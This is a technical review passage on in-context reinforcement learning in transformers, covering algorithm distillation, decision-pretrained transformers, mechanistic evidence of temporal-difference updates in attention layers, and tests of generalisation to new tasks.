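The learned procedure can also differ from the algorithm that trained the weights. Wang and colleagues trained a network with an algorithm that does no planning and tested it on a two-stage task. Each first action usually led to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and one state gave much more reward. If an action led to its less likely state and the agent got a reward, a learner that simply repeats rewarded actions would choose the same action again. The network tended to switch to the action that usually leads to the rewarded state, as a planner would, though Wang and colleagues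 acknowledge other possible explanations for this pattern. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance.

However, training on reward often fails to find the best procedure. On bandits with 5 arms and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 6.7 on average, about the same as the 6.6 earned by the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better procedure, but training on reward had not found it.

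The outcome of training also depends on luck. Duan and colleagues' results in a visual maze varied greatly with the network's starting weights. Wang and colleagues trained networks to learn from one attempt which of two unfamiliar images gave a reward, and 43% of runs reached the best possible performance with one architecture and 26% with a simpler one. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) points out that this kind of training approximates the best possible policy for the given mix of tasks if the network is expressive enough and training finds the best weights. The variation between runs suggests that training often doesn't find them.

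Transformers make the instability worse. Moeini and colleagues report that long-context models are hard to train by reinforcement learning. The remedies they list include using several discount factors at once, choosing tasks slightly beyond the agent's current ability, and using training objectives that don't depend on the size of the rewards.

### Imitating agents as they learn

Algorithm distillation avoids this problem by training the transformer to predict actions, much as a language model predicts words. Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. The procedure has three steps:

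1. Train a separate agent on each of many tasks with a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, and save its learning history, from its first random moves to its final policy.
2. Sample windows from these histories, each long enough to span several episodes, and train a transformer to predict every action from what came before it.
3. Freeze the transformer and let it act in a new task, starting with an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest drop out when it is full.

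The loss is

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

where θ stands for the transformer's weights, n numbers the tasks and t the steps, a is the action the source agent took, h is the history before it and o is the current observation. Rewards appear only as part of the history, and the loss never asks the model to increase them.

A model trained by imitation can still improve as it acts, because the agents in its training data were improving. Suppose the source agent's success rate rises by five percentage points per episode, and the context contains episodes from when that rate was 20%, 25% and 30%. The best prediction for the next episode is the behaviour of an agent that succeeds 35% of the time. When the model acts at that level, the new episode is added to its context, and the best prediction becomes the behaviour of an agent that succeeds 40% of the time.

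Laskin and colleagues tested small four-layer transformers on these tasks, among others:

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Result with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls | Find the arms that pay, after a reversal of the training pattern | Nearly as good as UCB, the source algorithm |
| Dark Room, a 9×9 grid | Find an invisible goal, knowing only its own position | As good as RL² after long training |
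| Dark Key-to-Door, a 9×9 grid | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door | Near-optimal on mostly unseen tasks |
| Watermaze, seen as 3D images | Find a hidden platform | Within 13% of RL² |

In the bandit, the arms more likely to give a reward were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. A network trained with RL² did well on the original pattern but adapted less well to the reversal. This makes sense because reward-based training encourages a network to exploit any regularity in its tasks. UCB treats all arms alike, so a model that imitates it is less likely to favor the odd ones. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar problem in their reward-trained networks, which did worse on independent arms after training on arms whose rewards were linked.

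Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and the model was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. Task diversity mattered here, as it did in regression. Models trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not learn new tasks in context, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

### What the histories have to show

To test whether the model needs to see an agent learning, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer architecture on expert behaviour only, with equally long contexts. This model mostly failed to improve in new tasks. An expert goes straight to the goal, so its records never show what to do when the goal is unknown. In Dark Room, the researchers also gave both models an initial context from a partly trained agent. The model trained on expert behaviour roughly maintained that agent's performance, while the model trained on learning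 histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

The context also has to be long enough to show progress. Signs of learning first appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. Earlier transformers for reinforcement learning used contexts much shorter than an episode, which is probably why they didn't improve by trial and error.

The distilled model learned from far fewer steps than its source. In the grid environments, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent, called actors, in parallel and updated one shared policy from all their experience. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's record separately. In each record, the policy therefore improves much faster than it could have from that actor's experience alone, and the transformer learned to improve at that pace. The researchers got a similar speed-up with a single actor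 by keeping only every tenth episode, which shortened histories of 2,000 episodes to 200. The source algorithm still performed slightly better after enough training, but it needed separate weights for every task.

This speed-up also means that the model can't simply be repeating the source's updates, because it doesn't have the data they used. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained model would do instead:

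π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

Here π(a | x) is the probability of action a in context x, and M ranges over the possible tasks. The model estimates how likely each task is and averages the source's action probabilities across tasks, weighted by those likelihoods. If the context makes it 80% likely that the goal is on the left, and the source would go left 90% of the time in that task and 20% otherwise, the model goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

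If the context held everything the source algorithm had used, knowing the task wouldn't help the model predict the source's actions, because the source chose them from the same record. For example, a model that perfectly imitated UCB from a complete history would act exactly as UCB does. Knowing the task helps only when the context leaves something out, such as the steps before the window or the experience of the other 99 actors. The model then has to make up for the missing information with what it learned in training about the family of tasks. In a room with one hidden goal, a rule as simple as returning to wherever a reward appeared might be enough.

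### Predicting the best action

The decision-pretrained transformer doesn't need examples of improvement. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model a set of past interactions with a task and a state from the same task, the query state. The label was the optimal action in that state. The interactions could come from any source, including random play. The loss is

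L(θ) = −E [ Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ) ]

where M_θ is the transformer, a* the optimal action, s the query state and Dⱼ the first j interactions. E means the average over training tasks and data sets. Because the loss covers every j, the model has to make the best of short records as well as long ones.

Distilled experts are also trained to predict expert actions, yet they failed to explore. The difference is that their context contains only expert behaviour, whereas the decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict expert actions from a context of another policy's unskilled or random attempts.

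In a new task, the model starts with no data, chooses actions, and adds each finished episode to its context. It explores because it samples its actions from its predicted probabilities. If the data so far imply a 70% chance that arm A is best and a 30% chance that arm B is, a well-trained model assigns those probabilities to the two arms and still tries B 30% of the time. Lee and colleagues dropped this sampling only when the model received a fixed data set and couldn't collect more. In that case, it always took the most probable action.

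Sampling in this way is the same as Thompson sampling, which also picks each arm with the probability that it is best. Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence for a perfectly trained model. In their experiments on bandits with five arms, the transformer did about as well as Thompson sampling and UCB. For tasks with many steps, the equivalent method chooses one guess about the task and acts on it for a whole episode. The proof therefore requires a model that also receives its earlier actions in the current episode as input. The model in the experiments doesn't receive them, and Lee and colleagues describe it as an approximation.

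The model was tested in a 10×10 Dark Room on 20 goals held out from training. Given records of random play that averaged 1.1 per episode, it earned 61.5. It also did better than algorithm distillation on this kind of data, because a distilled model is trained to produce a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, not the best one. When it had to collect its own data, it solved the new tasks faster than a distilled model and ended with higher rewards than RL².

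The model can also learn to use structure that the algorithm generating its training data ignored. In one set of bandit problems, a hidden linear formula linked the arms' rewards, so pulling one arm gave information about others. Lee and colleagues generated the training interactions with a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. The transformer clearly outperformed that algorithm and came close to one that was given the features in the formula.

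Optimal labels are hard to obtain, since anyone who can supply them has already solved the training tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore tried labels and interactions from agents trained by conventional reinforcement learning. The resulting model did about as well as the original and better than algorithm distillation trained on the same data, so much of the advantage comes from the choice of what to predict. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) centres its theory on this choice, treating the decision-pretrained transformer as one of three training set-ups that differ in which expert supplies the action to predict.

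Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, train a transformer without any optimal labels. They use the actions of mediocre agents and give the better actions more weight. An action's weight is exp(A/η), where η is a constant and A is the estimated advantage, meaning how much more reward the action brings than the agent's average choice in that state. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with an advantage of −1. In many of their tests, the model performed about as well as a decision-pretrained transformer.

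### Learning histories without a learner

Algorithm distillation needs thousands of training runs of conventional reinforcement learning, which is unstable and sensitive to its settings. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the learning histories with synthetic ones. A fixed policy acted completely at random at first, and the share of random actions was lowered slightly after every step. The resulting record looks like an agent improving, although no agent is learning from rewards. In the grid environments, the policy was a program that was given the goal's location from the start.

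Transformers trained on these records still improved by trial and error on goals they hadn't seen, and they could outperform the best policy in the records. When Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering the noise early, the best recorded policy in Dark Room earned 6.36, while the trained model earned 14.08. The corresponding scores were 1.0 and 1.74 in Key-to-Door, and 0.52 and 0.92 in a water maze. One plausible explanation is that the model continues the trend of falling noise beyond the point where the records stop.

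The method only partly worked when the best policy in the Key-to-Door data earned just 15% of the maximum. The model learned to collect the key but not to find the door, probably because the data contained too few examples of opening it. Spreading the fake improvement over 2,000 episodes worked best. With 200 episodes, the records contained too little exploration, and with 10,000, the improvement was probably too slow to be noticeable within one context window.

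### A compressed memory

Fitting several episodes into the context takes a lot of computation when episodes are long. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues addressed this with recurrent algorithm distillation. Their model keeps its most recent steps in full. When the space for these steps fills up, a second transformer compresses them and the existing summary into a new summary of fixed size. In Dark Room, the summary takes up 15 tokens, and the model keeps at most 25 recent steps, little more than one episode. The standard model it was compared with keeps 80 steps, or four episodes.

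| Environment | Context in tokens, standard | Context in tokens, recurrent | Computation per action, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 19% |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 42% |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 1,200 | 300 | 7% |

The recurrent model earned more reward than the standard one in both grid environments and generally matched or beat it on the robot tasks. In Key-to-Door, though, a decision-pretrained transformer did better than both.

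An interrupted bandit task tested the memory directly. The model made 50 pulls, went through a series of meaningless steps without reward, and then made 50 more pulls. A standard model with a short context lost the information from the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. One with a long context handled 50 meaningless steps, the number used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. The recurrent model did about as well as UCB at both longer delays, so its summary preserved the relevant information about the arms even over interruptions longer than any in training.

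The recurrent model is harder to train because the training signal has to pass back through a chain of compressions. On the interrupted bandit, it needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance and was the slowest of the three to converge. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation. Reward-based training has the same kind of trouble with long contexts, but here it occurs even though the model only has to imitate.

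### How much of the algorithm arises unprompted?

The reward-trained networks of 2016 are the best evidence that a learning procedure can arise without being demonstrated. They received no examples of learning and no correct actions, yet they developed ways of exploring that suited their tasks. But their designers encouraged learning by giving them a memory that lasted for the whole task, including the reward in the input, and choosing tasks that no fixed policy could solve. Similarly, in next-token training, an internal optimizer appeared only when the rule behind the data changed from one sequence to the next. The 2016 networks were also recurrent, so they are weaker evidence about transformers.

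Algorithm distillation is weaker evidence because its training data already contain examples of the improvement that the model learns to produce. It mainly shows that a transformer can represent a process of improvement and apply it to new tasks. Noise distillation is a less clear case, because no learning algorithm produced its training records. The model had to learn by itself to connect rewards with better actions, although the records still contained examples of improvement.

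The decision-pretrained transformer is closest to the regression experiments, where training also supplied the right answer for every context without specifying how to find it. As Lee and colleagues stress, the loss does not train the model to explore, but its exploration also depends on their decision to sample actions instead of taking the most probable one.

Wang and colleagues' bandit with the informative arm shows how much this difference can matter. That arm is never the best one, so a perfectly trained decision-pretrained transformer would give it zero probability and never pull it. A distilled model with a complete history would pull it only if its source algorithm had. The reward-trained network learned to pull it because it was trained only to increase reward, and the information led to more reward later.

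## What do in-context reinforcement learners compute?

Some in-context reinforcement learners compute temporal-difference updates, a standard way of estimating future reward, and researchers have found the attention weights that perform these updates. These learners are small transformers trained to estimate values, not to choose actions. Nobody has identified the algorithm used by agents trained with algorithm distillation, and a very simple rule could explain some of their best-known results.

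### Going back to where the reward was

Soon after the algorithm distillation paper appeared in 2022, one critic objected that an agent in Dark Room doesn't need a reinforcement learning algorithm, because it only has to return to where it last got a reward, or wander if its context contains no reward.

The rules of the environment in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* make this almost optimal. The room has 9 × 9 squares, the agent starts each episode at the centre, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The furthest goals are in the corners, four moves across and four up or down, so the agent can reach any goal it knows in at most 8 moves. It can then stand still and collect a reward at every remaining step. Because the goal never moves between episodes, the agent learns everything about the task from one success. Each later success puts the goal's position back into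 the context, so the agent still has it when older episodes drop out.

Finding the goal isn't hard either. The 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of 20, each starting next to the centre, so a methodical agent could search the whole room in four episodes. Random wandering takes longer, but the tests ran for 1,000 episodes.

The smooth learning curves in the paper are consistent with the rule because they are averages over 100 runs. Suppose a wandering agent finds the goal in a quarter of episodes. Under the rule, each run would jump from failure to near-perfect play right after its first success. But the share of runs in which the agent has found the goal would be 25% after one episode, 44% after two and 58% after three, so the average would look like gradual learning.

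The bandit with the reversed pattern of good arms is better evidence. The model did nearly as well as UCB on this bandit, so it can't simply have memorised which arms are good. The result also counts against the bandit version of the critic's rule, which repeats an arm until it fails to give a reward and then switches. With two arms that give rewards 90% and 60% of the time, this rule pulls the better arm only 80% of the time, while UCB gradually settles on it. But a bandit has no places to move between, and the researchers trained a separate model for each environment, so the bandit result is weak evidence about what the Dark Room model computes.

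When episodes from partly trained agents filled its initial context, the Dark Room model also improved on their play, and it became nearly optimal faster when those agents were better. The rule predicts this difference in speed, since better agents reach the goal more often and so leave more successes in the context. But it doesn't predict gradual improvement, because the model could go straight to the goal once its context contained a success. The experiment therefore rules out the rule alone, but it is consistent with the critic's suspicion that the model combines the rule with imitation and so acts less competently when the play in its context is less competent.

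Dark Key-to-Door requires the agent to remember two places instead of one. The agent starts on a random square at most 16 moves from the key, the door is at most 16 moves from the key, and an episode lasts 50 steps. An agent that plays near-optimally on unseen tasks therefore can't be relying on a stored list of key and door positions, but it could be following a rule for revisiting the two places.

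All these tests compare behaviour, but several different methods could produce the same behaviour. Researchers have made more progress on a simpler problem, where they can read the algorithm from the weights.

### Temporal-difference learning

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it keeps following its current policy. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, estimates values by comparing neighbouring states. After each step it corrects the value of the state s that the agent has just left:

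V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and α the step size. The term in brackets is the TD error. Suppose a step brings no reward, the next state has a value of 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. If the current estimate is 0, the error is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 0.45. Repeating the step raises it to 0.675, and further repetitions bring it closer to 0.9.

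TD's target includes an estimate of future reward, so TD can learn from a step before the episode ends. The main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, uses the reward the agent actually collects, so it can only update after the episode is over.

When there are too many states to list, the agent can describe each state by a list of features φ(s) and estimate its value as w·φ(s). The update becomes

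w ← w + α [r + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)] φ(s)

The TD update has the same form as a gradient step in regression with r + γ w·φ(s′) as the target. It is not gradient descent on a squared error, because the target also depends on w and TD ignores this dependence when it computes the step.

### A TD update in an attention layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a linear self-attention layer can perform one temporal difference (TD) update on all the steps in its context at once. Each token holds the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. The query token holds the features of the state to be evaluated and zeros elsewhere.

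The construction closely follows the one for regression. No token stores w. Instead, each layer rewrites the reward slot of every token, so that it holds the TD error that remains:

rⱼ ← rⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ φ(sᵢ) · [φ(sⱼ) − γφ(s′ⱼ)]

In regression, the layer compared each example's input with the input of the token it was updating. In reinforcement learning, it compares the features of each state with the difference between the features of two successive states. The query's slot ends up holding the negative of the estimated value.

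For example, suppose an agent moves from state A to state B without a reward, and then from B to the end with a reward of 1. Each state has its own feature, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The context contains two steps, so the step size 1/n is 0.5.

| Layers applied | Slot in A's token | Slot in B's token | Implied value of A | Implied value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
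| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The first layer raises only the estimate for B, and the estimate for A doesn't rise until the second layer. When every state has its own feature, each layer extends a reward's effect one step further back, so a shallow network can't take distant rewards into account.

### Does training find these weights?

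Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a network that applies the same linear layer three times. They used random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a row of states. Each version had new transition probabilities, rewards and features. The researchers let TD adjust every weight and trained the network only to estimate values. After 4,000 tasks, the learned matrices closely matched the construction, apart from a scale factor.

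Training always produced TD in networks with two, three or four layers. It could instead have produced the residual gradient method, which the same network can run with only two more nonzero blocks in one matrix. Unlike TD, this method accounts for the target's dependence on w.

A one-layer transformer learned simpler weights that ignore the next state. These work equally well because all the values start at zero, so the first TD error is just the reward. The one-layer result therefore isn't evidence that the transformer learned TD in particular. The paper's theorem about training also covers only one layer. It proves that once the weights enter a certain set, the average training update keeps them there, but it doesn't prove that training reaches the set.

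The tasks also had to vary. TD did not appear in the network when every task had the same features, or the same starting and transition probabilities. Von Oswald and colleagues' next-token models had similarly needed varied data.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) tested whether networks learn to implement TD in context only because they are trained with TD. It compared networks trained with TD to networks trained on Monte Carlo returns, which involve no TD updates. Each run used a 30-layer network with shared weights and 20,000 tasks. Both kinds of training led to the TD weights, and even the leftover noise in the matrices looked alike. So, at least in this setting, the in-context algorithm is not a copy of the training algorithm.

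The same paper proves that, as the number of layers grows without limit, the TD weights become a global minimiser of the training loss. The loss measures the size of the average update that training would make, which is zero when the predictions are right. Any other weights that gave exact values would therefore also minimise it, so the result doesn't single out the TD weights. The proof also assumes a prompt that lists every state with its exact average successor, which an agent would not normally know. Still, the network doesn't need to be extremely deep. With γ = 0.9, the expected TD error after 30 layers is at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the largest reward.

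### Softmax attention and generated steps

Two papers from May 2026 extend the theory to more realistic models. In the first, *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) use softmax attention instead of linear attention. Their network corrects a state's estimated value by a weighted sum of the TD errors in the context, with more weight on errors from similar states. They proved that the estimates converge if more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention goes to visits to that same state, which is over 95% for γ = 0.9. At that level the network hardly generalises between similar states and works almost like a table with one entry per state.

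When the researchers trained a three-layer network of this kind, its attention first became concentrated on matching states. The weights that combine rewards and values then took on the signs of a TD error, positive for the reward and the next value and negative for the current value. The regression network similarly learned to copy before it learned a gradient step. But the three-layer network had less to learn, because the researchers built in the operation that passes each value back to the preceding token.

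*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) replaces multiple layers with chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate results before its answer. A single linear layer writes the coefficients w into a new token, reads them back and writes an improved version. Each generated token is the result of one TD update on the whole context, so the number of updates no longer depends on the number of layers. The coefficients also appear explicitly in the output, whereas they are only implicit in the layered construction.

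The error falls by at least a constant factor with each generated token until it reaches a floor set by the amount of data. Doubling the context roughly halves this floor. When the layer was trained on 5,000 tasks with 16 generated steps each, only the blocks of weights that the theory requires grew noticeably. But the layer's "thoughts" are lists of numbers, so the experiment shows little about how language models reason in words.

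### From estimating values to choosing actions

An agent that only estimates values for a fixed policy doesn't get better at its task. Other papers from 2026 show how transformers can carry out algorithms that also improve the policy. One is SARSA, which estimates the value of each action in each state and bases its target on the action the agent takes next. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) compares transformers with a SARSA teacher on new tasks. A linear-attention model matched the teacher after training on 5,000 tasks, while softmax models with one or two heads stopped improving early. With only 100 training tasks, the linear model's average return was 0.29, compared with 0.08 for the one-head softmax model. According to the paper, the softmax models did worse because a softmax head can only approximate the SARSA update.

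Softmax is more useful for Q-learning, whose target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the target doesn't depend on what the agent actually did next, Q-learning can find a good policy from records of a bad one. But each update requires finding a maximum. In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) use a softmax layer to approximate the maximum and a linear layer to perform the update. The softmax weights each action in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. If two actions have values of 1 and 0.5, the weighted average is 0.87 at τ = 0.5 and 0.997 at τ = 0.1.

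A lower temperature τ brings the layer closer to true Q-learning but makes training slower. Near the solution, the number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵ in the worst case, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32.

The network developed the predicted weights, including those that select the best action. But a fixed mask already limited each step in the context to the actions available in its next state, and the network was trained to imitate the results of Q-learning updates. This imitation makes the result weaker evidence of discovery than the value-estimation experiments, where training supplied no updates to copy. None of these papers identifies the algorithm inside an agent that learned to act from reward alone.

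### TD errors in a language model

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) also reports evidence of TD in Llama 3 70B. The researchers gave the model three simple reinforcement learning tasks, which it could solve in context. They analysed its residual stream with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features. Some of these features closely matched TD errors, even though the model had been trained only to predict the next token.

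A match of this kind doesn't show that the model uses the features, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Demircan and colleagues therefore intervened on them and found that the features play a causal role in computing both TD errors and Q-values, the estimated values of actions.

This is stronger evidence of error-driven learning than any study that looked for gradient descent in language models has found. It is less complete than the results for small networks, where researchers can follow the whole update through the weights. Because SARSA and Q-learning both use TD errors, finding such errors doesn't by itself show which algorithm the model runs.

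### Are decision-pretrained transformers posterior samplers?

Lee and colleagues proved that a decision-pretrained transformer, if perfectly trained, is equivalent to posterior sampling, which in bandits is Thompson sampling. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether this holds for models trained in practice. They derived two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet.

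First, only the relevant totals should matter, which in the simplest bandits are the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. The model should treat an arm with rewards of 0, 1 and 1 the same as one with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. To test this, the researchers sorted the records in the context by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus noise that left the total unchanged, and checked whether the model's action probabilities changed.

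The second condition, the martingale property, is that a model's current probability should equal the average of its later probabilities, taken over the data the model itself predicts. Suppose a model gives arm A a 60% chance of being best. More data may raise or lower this figure, but the average should stay at 60%. If the average were 70%, the model should already have assigned arm A a 70% chance.

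Standard decision-pretrained transformers predict only actions, so they can't generate the future data that the second test needs. Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of good play, such as runs of Thompson sampling.

| Model | Only totals matter | Martingale property |
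|---|---|---|
| Standard | Failed every test | Not testable |
| DPT′ | Failed every test | Failed every test |
| GDPT | Failed every test | Failed all but two tests |

Both exceptions were in bandits with all-or-nothing rewards, with p-values just above 0.09. Data order was not the main cause of the failures. When the researchers changed the architecture so that order couldn't matter, the standard model and DPT′ still failed when rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test.

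The martingale failures of DPT′ are hard to interpret because a perfect model trained on the same labels could fail too. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability, and arm B always gives 0.5. A perfect DPT′ would predict "A, reward 1" half the time and "B, reward 0.5" the other half, since A is the best arm only when its reward is 1. Adding the first prediction to the context makes A certain to be best, and adding the second leaves its chance at 50%, so the average chance that A is best rises from 50% to 75%. GDPT avoids this problem because it also learns from pulls with poor rewards, so its failures are better evidence that the model is imperfect.

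The p-values, many of them below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, don't measure how large the violations are. With 5,000 samples, an average shift of half a percentage point in an action's probability would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹² if individual shifts had a standard deviation of five points. Records with sorted or replaced rewards are also unlike anything in the training data, so a model could fail these tests and still be close to posterior sampling on ordinary records.

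In bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT earned almost as much reward as Thompson sampling, both when it chose its own actions and when it worked from a fixed record, but its action probabilities on fixed records differed measurably from those of Thompson sampling.

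## How far do in-context reinforcement learners generalise to unseen tasks and environments?

In-context reinforcement learners usually adapt to new goals and changed conditions in a familiar task, but they often fail at new tasks without a demonstration. Few researchers have tested whether transformers trained from scratch generalise to new sets of actions or entirely new domains. Language models can attempt almost any task that can be described in text, but they may improve by reasoning in writing rather than by running a learning algorithm in the forward pass.

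### Five kinds of novelty

Papers in this field often report success on "unseen tasks", which can mean very different things:

| What is new | Example | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The goal is in a square where it never was in training | Usually good |
| Physical conditions | Gravity is 10% stronger | Usually good |
| The task, in a known domain | A robot arm that has practised opening and closing doors has to lock one | Mixed with demonstrations, mostly poor without |
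| The set of actions | The controls are in a different order, or there are more of them | A few successes in simple environments |
| The domain | A model trained on robot arms has to drive a car | Few tests, apart from language models |

Many studies test generalisation only on new goals. Lee and colleagues, for example, held out 20 of the 100 possible goals in Dark Room. A model trained on the other 80 has already learned the size of the room, what each action does and that there is exactly one goal to find. Dong and colleagues also draw their test tasks from the same family as their training tasks. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues still used hidden goals in three of their five environments, though they made the test harder by placing training goals near the centre and test goals near the edges.

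Success with new goals is also the easiest result to explain with a simple rule, such as returning to where the last reward was. Tests with the other kinds of novelty are therefore more informative about whether a model has learned a general method.

### One model for many domains

In *Vintix* (2025), Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues trained a single transformer with 300 million weights on 87 tasks in four domains: simulated walking robots and similar machines, a robot arm, a pair of robot hands and a simulated industrial plant. They used algorithm distillation on synthetic learning histories, which they generated by applying Zisman and colleagues' noise method to a skilled demonstrator's actions. They scored performance on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% matches the demonstrator.

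Starting with an empty context, the model improved over successive episodes of its training tasks until it nearly matched the demonstrators. It also came close when the researchers changed gravity by 10% or made the surrounding medium more viscous, although it needed more episodes. The model had much more difficulty with new tasks, for which the paper shows one success and one failure in each of two domains. With the robot arm, it reached 47% at unlocking a door but did no better than random at picking objects from a bin. With the robot hands, it reached 31% at opening a door but did worse than random at a task with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

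In their next paper, *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger transformer, with 928 million weights, on 209 tasks in ten domains and kept 46 tasks for testing. They switched from algorithm distillation to the decision-pretrained transformer, using the demonstrator's actions as labels. They also changed how the model produces actions. In robotics, an action is a list of continuous numbers, and there may be several good ones. If steering left or right around an obstacle works equally well, a model that predicts the average will steer straight into it. Vintix II instead learns to turn random noise into an action, so it can steer sometimes left and sometimes right.

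The researchers tested the model with an empty context, where it had to learn by trial and error, and with a context containing up to 2,500 steps of a demonstrator doing the new task.

| Domain | What was new | Empty context | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots and similar machines (MuJoCo) | Gravity or viscosity | 98% | 95% |
| Industrial plant (Industrial-Benchmark) | The plant's setpoint | 100% | 94% |
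| Driving (MetaDrive) | Road layout | 98% | 102% |
| Heating and cooling (SinerGym) | Weather | 79% | 92% |
| Energy use in homes (CityLearn) | Months of the year | 80% | 78% |
| Control problems (ControlGym) | Two variants and one new equation | 100%, 100% and −450% | 100% |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | Task | 18% | 58% |
| Two-dimensional physics games (Kinetix) | Task | 33% | 32% |
| Humanoid body (HumEnv) | Pose or movement | 10% | 10% |
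| Pair of robot hands (Bi-DexHands) | Task | −48% | −20% |

Most of these figures are plain averages of the paper's per-task scores. The figures with demonstrations for driving, heating, energy use and control problems are the paper's own domain scores, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results and so can hide a failure as bad as the −450% on the new equation.

The model did well in the first five domains, where only the conditions changed, but badly in the last four, where the task was new. Results split the same way within the control domain, where the model did well on the two variants, which resembled training problems, and badly on the third problem, which did not.

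### Learning by trial or by imitation

Demonstrations helped most with the robot arm. With them, the model almost matched the demonstrator on three of the five new tasks: locking a door, unlocking a door and inserting an object by hand. It scored 60%, 20% and 10% on these three without demonstrations. It scored zero on the other two either way.

A model that follows demonstrations in its context learns by imitation, so it doesn't have to explore or work out which actions led to reward. Raparthy and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers could also learn new video games this way, from a handful of demonstrations. Claims about in-context reinforcement learning therefore need evidence from runs that start with an empty context.

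In those runs, Vintix II was not clearly better than its predecessor on new tasks. It scored about 20% at unlocking the door, compared with 47% for the first model, and about the same as the first model at opening a door with the robot hands. It was still at random level in the bin task and below random in the kettle task. The comparison for the robot arm is not quite fair, because the second study fixed the goal's position within each task, so the training data covered far fewer positions. Still, the results on these four tasks are no evidence that more than twice as many training tasks and three times as many weights made the model better at learning new tasks by trial and error.

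Exploration seems to be the main weakness. With demonstrations, the model matched the demonstrator on all 45 robot arm tasks used in training, but when it started with an empty context, it scored 10% or less on six of them. It had clearly learned how to do these six tasks, so it must have failed to find out which one it was facing. Polubarov and colleagues similarly describe the model's ability to explore as limited. They also note that earlier work, including the paper on AMAGO-2, a transformer agent trained on reward, described adaptation to the five new robot arm tasks without extra information as an unrealistic expectation.

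The training objective may contribute to this weakness. A decision-pretrained transformer explores only by sampling from its predictions, which may not be enough to find a reward that requires a long sequence of correct movements.

The model did better on unseen goal positions in the 45 training tasks, scoring 85% from an empty context. That was 3% better than REGENT, an earlier agent that looks up relevant demonstrations and had 100 expert episodes to draw on.

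### Does new physics require learning?

A model might score well under new physical conditions without using its context, so the good scores are weaker evidence of learning than they look.

One reason is that the models are scored relative to the demonstrator. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the demonstrator earns 1,000 under the original physics but 222 under the altered physics, which suggests that nobody retrained it for the new conditions. If so, a model could score 100% without adapting, by copying the behaviour the demonstrator learned under the original physics.

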